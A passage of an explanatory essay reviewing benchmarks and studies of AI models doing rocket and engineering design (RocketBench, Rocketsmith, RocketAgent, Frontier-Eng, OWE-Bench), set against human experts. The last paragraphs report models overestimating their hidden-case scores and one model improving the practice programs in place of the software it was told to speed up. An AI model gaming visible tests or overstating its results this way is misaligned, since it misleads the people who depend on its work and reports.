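However, Hinton's argument is based on knowledge per connection, and a model can score well on that because it has read so much. At 300 words a minute without a break, a person would need almost 5,000 years to read a trillion tokens. People do better on knowledge per word read. Backpropagation may be the better method for compressing a huge amount of text into a limited number of weights, but the brain's method may be better for someone with plenty of synapses and only a few years to learn, such as a university student of rocket engineering.

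### Designing rockets in simulation

Simonds (2025) also tested language models on rocket design in *LLMs for Engineering*. His benchmark, RocketBench, connects a language model to a flight simulator for high-powered rockets, the large hobby rockets that university teams build. The model chooses a commercial motor, the dimensions and materials of the body, nose and fins, the parachutes and the launch angle. The simulator returns the results of the flight, and the model can then try again.

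In the altitude task, the rocket had to reach 3,048 metres (10,000 feet) in a light wind. Half the score depended on how close it came to that height, and the rest on whether it held together, how far it drifted, how gently it landed and what it cost. In the harder landing task, the rocket had to come down at a point 5.65 kilometres from the launch site, and accuracy counted for three-quarters of the score.

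For comparison, Simonds recruited one person with several years of experience in university rocket competitions, who used the same interface and had ten attempts at each task. The language models were all released in 2024 or early 2025. The table shows each model's average over ten separate designs made without feedback, and the expert's first attempts.

| Designer | Altitude, average | Altitude, best with feedback | Landing, average | Landing, best with feedback |
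|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6 | 57 | 15.3 | Under 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 29.3 | About 45 |
| o1 | 60.6 | About 69 | 31.2 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.1 | 75.7 | 28.5 | About 69 |
| Human expert | 44.3 (first) | 76.6 | 46 (first) | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after reinforcement learning | – | 80.0 | – | 95.6 |

Most of the models began the altitude task with better designs than the expert's, so they had evidently learned a lot about rockets from text. But the expert improved faster and reached the best altitude score on the fifth attempt. Claude 3.7 and o1 levelled off below that score even with 30 attempts. On the landing task, the expert soon scored above 90, and the best model fell about 20 points short.

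Simonds then trained Qwen2.5, a model with only 7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on each task. It outperformed the expert on both, and its best rocket landed within 12 metres of the target. The model learned this even though it takes up only about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, which is less than the memory of a gaming card and thousands of times less than the brain's capacity.

The model needed far more practice than the expert. Simonds estimates that it used about 3,000 simulated flights to pass the expert, who needed five attempts to reach the best altitude score. The comparison is uneven because the expert had years of experience with real rockets, but the gap resembles the one in reading, where people learn more from each example.

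RocketBench is a narrow test. One expert with ten tries is a weak standard for human ability, and Simonds chose the scoring weights by judgement. The trained model learned to do well on one fixed set of conditions with a known scoring formula, which is a small part of what an engineering student learns. Simulation also leaves out most of the difficulty of building a rocket.

### From simulation to flight

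Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026), in *Rocketsmith*, did build rockets. They wanted to avoid the weakness Simonds found, so their system doesn't rely on a language model to work out numbers from simulation results. The model plans the work and writes instructions for standard programs, which calculate stability, simulate flights, draw the parts and estimate their weight. The researchers printed four rockets, each 80 to 115 centimetres tall, and launched them near Pittsburgh in May 2026.

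All four rockets flew straight, and two landed in good enough condition to fly again. One of the others split open when its parachute-release charge fired. The last failed to separate, so its parachute never opened and it buried itself about four metres deep in the soil. The two rockets with altimeters reached 276 metres instead of the predicted 339, and 479 instead of 570. Pak and colleagues regard this as consistent with the simulation, but the predictions were about a fifth too high. The researchers also made design choices, assembled the rockets and fixed problems, and they flew no rockets designed without the system, so the flights don't show how much the model contributed.

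Rocket engines are harder because the design choices depend on one another. *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the early design of small liquid-fuelled thrust chambers, the part of an engine where the propellants burn and the hot gas leaves through a nozzle. A propellant mixture that performs well may produce more heat than the cooling channels in the wall can carry away, and changing the mixture changes the injector, the chamber's shape and the stresses in the metal.

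In the main example, the system searched for a workable cooling design and found none. After engineers approved a change to the engine's operating conditions, it found workable designs for the parts and went on to simulate the combustion and structure. The system keeps an exact record of every accepted number and what depends on it. When a number changes, it marks the affected results as out of date and blocks later programs from using them. Long engineering work clearly requires this kind of memory, but the record is stored outside the model and takes very little bandwidth to read. The evidence comes from one simulated design and some tests of separate parts, so it doesn't show much about how the system would handle a real engine.

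### Longer engineering jobs

Tests across many branches of engineering show more clearly where models still fall short. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) contains 47 tasks, from charging a battery quickly without damaging it to designing a lighter tower. The model receives a score after every attempt and keeps revising. GPT-5.4 was the most reliable of eight models, but the tasks were hard for all of them. Improvements became smaller, and they became rarer in proportion to the number of attempts, so the hundredth attempt was about a tenth as likely as the tenth to produce one. Running several series of attempts in parallel produced more varied solutions, but the hardest improvements still required a long series.

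Engineers usually don't get a score after every attempt, and *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) didn't give AI models one either. It tested 14 models on 26 tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models could check their work on some example cases, but hidden cases determined the final score. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6% on a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is an estimate of the best result possible with current technology. GPT-6 Astra came second with 44.2%.

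These scores can't show how models compare with engineers, because the scale isn't based on human performance. They also understate what models can do on ordinary work, because the researchers rejected tasks that a leading model already did well on.

One task was to design an electric aircraft from a catalogue of parts. The models couldn't run the simulator used to judge their designs, so they measured parts, wrote their own models of the physics and made a few practice flights. Each final design then had to complete 34 hidden flights with different winds, missions and manufacturing variations. Only one of 112 attempts reached the top score.

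The models didn't seem to need more knowledge. Cole and colleagues let five models search a saved copy of the web, and the models' scores hardly changed, even in a separate test where nearly every run used the search. A longer time limit made a larger difference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher on the aircraft when its instructions allowed eight hours instead of four, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The hardware and weights were the same in both cases.

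The models were good at choosing the best of their own designs but bad at judging how that design would perform in conditions they hadn't tested. Their work scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the examples, in the tasks where the researchers could compare the two. The models also overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. This result gives some support to Heninger's view that responding well to completely novel situations would be particularly hard for AI.

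Extra checking didn't help because the models' checks resembled the examples they already had. For example, in a task to speed up a programming language, GPT-6.1 Sol improved the practice programs instead of the software that runs them. Cole and colleagues suggest that developers may cause such behaviour by rewarding models in training for passing tests the models can see, but they haven't tested this.
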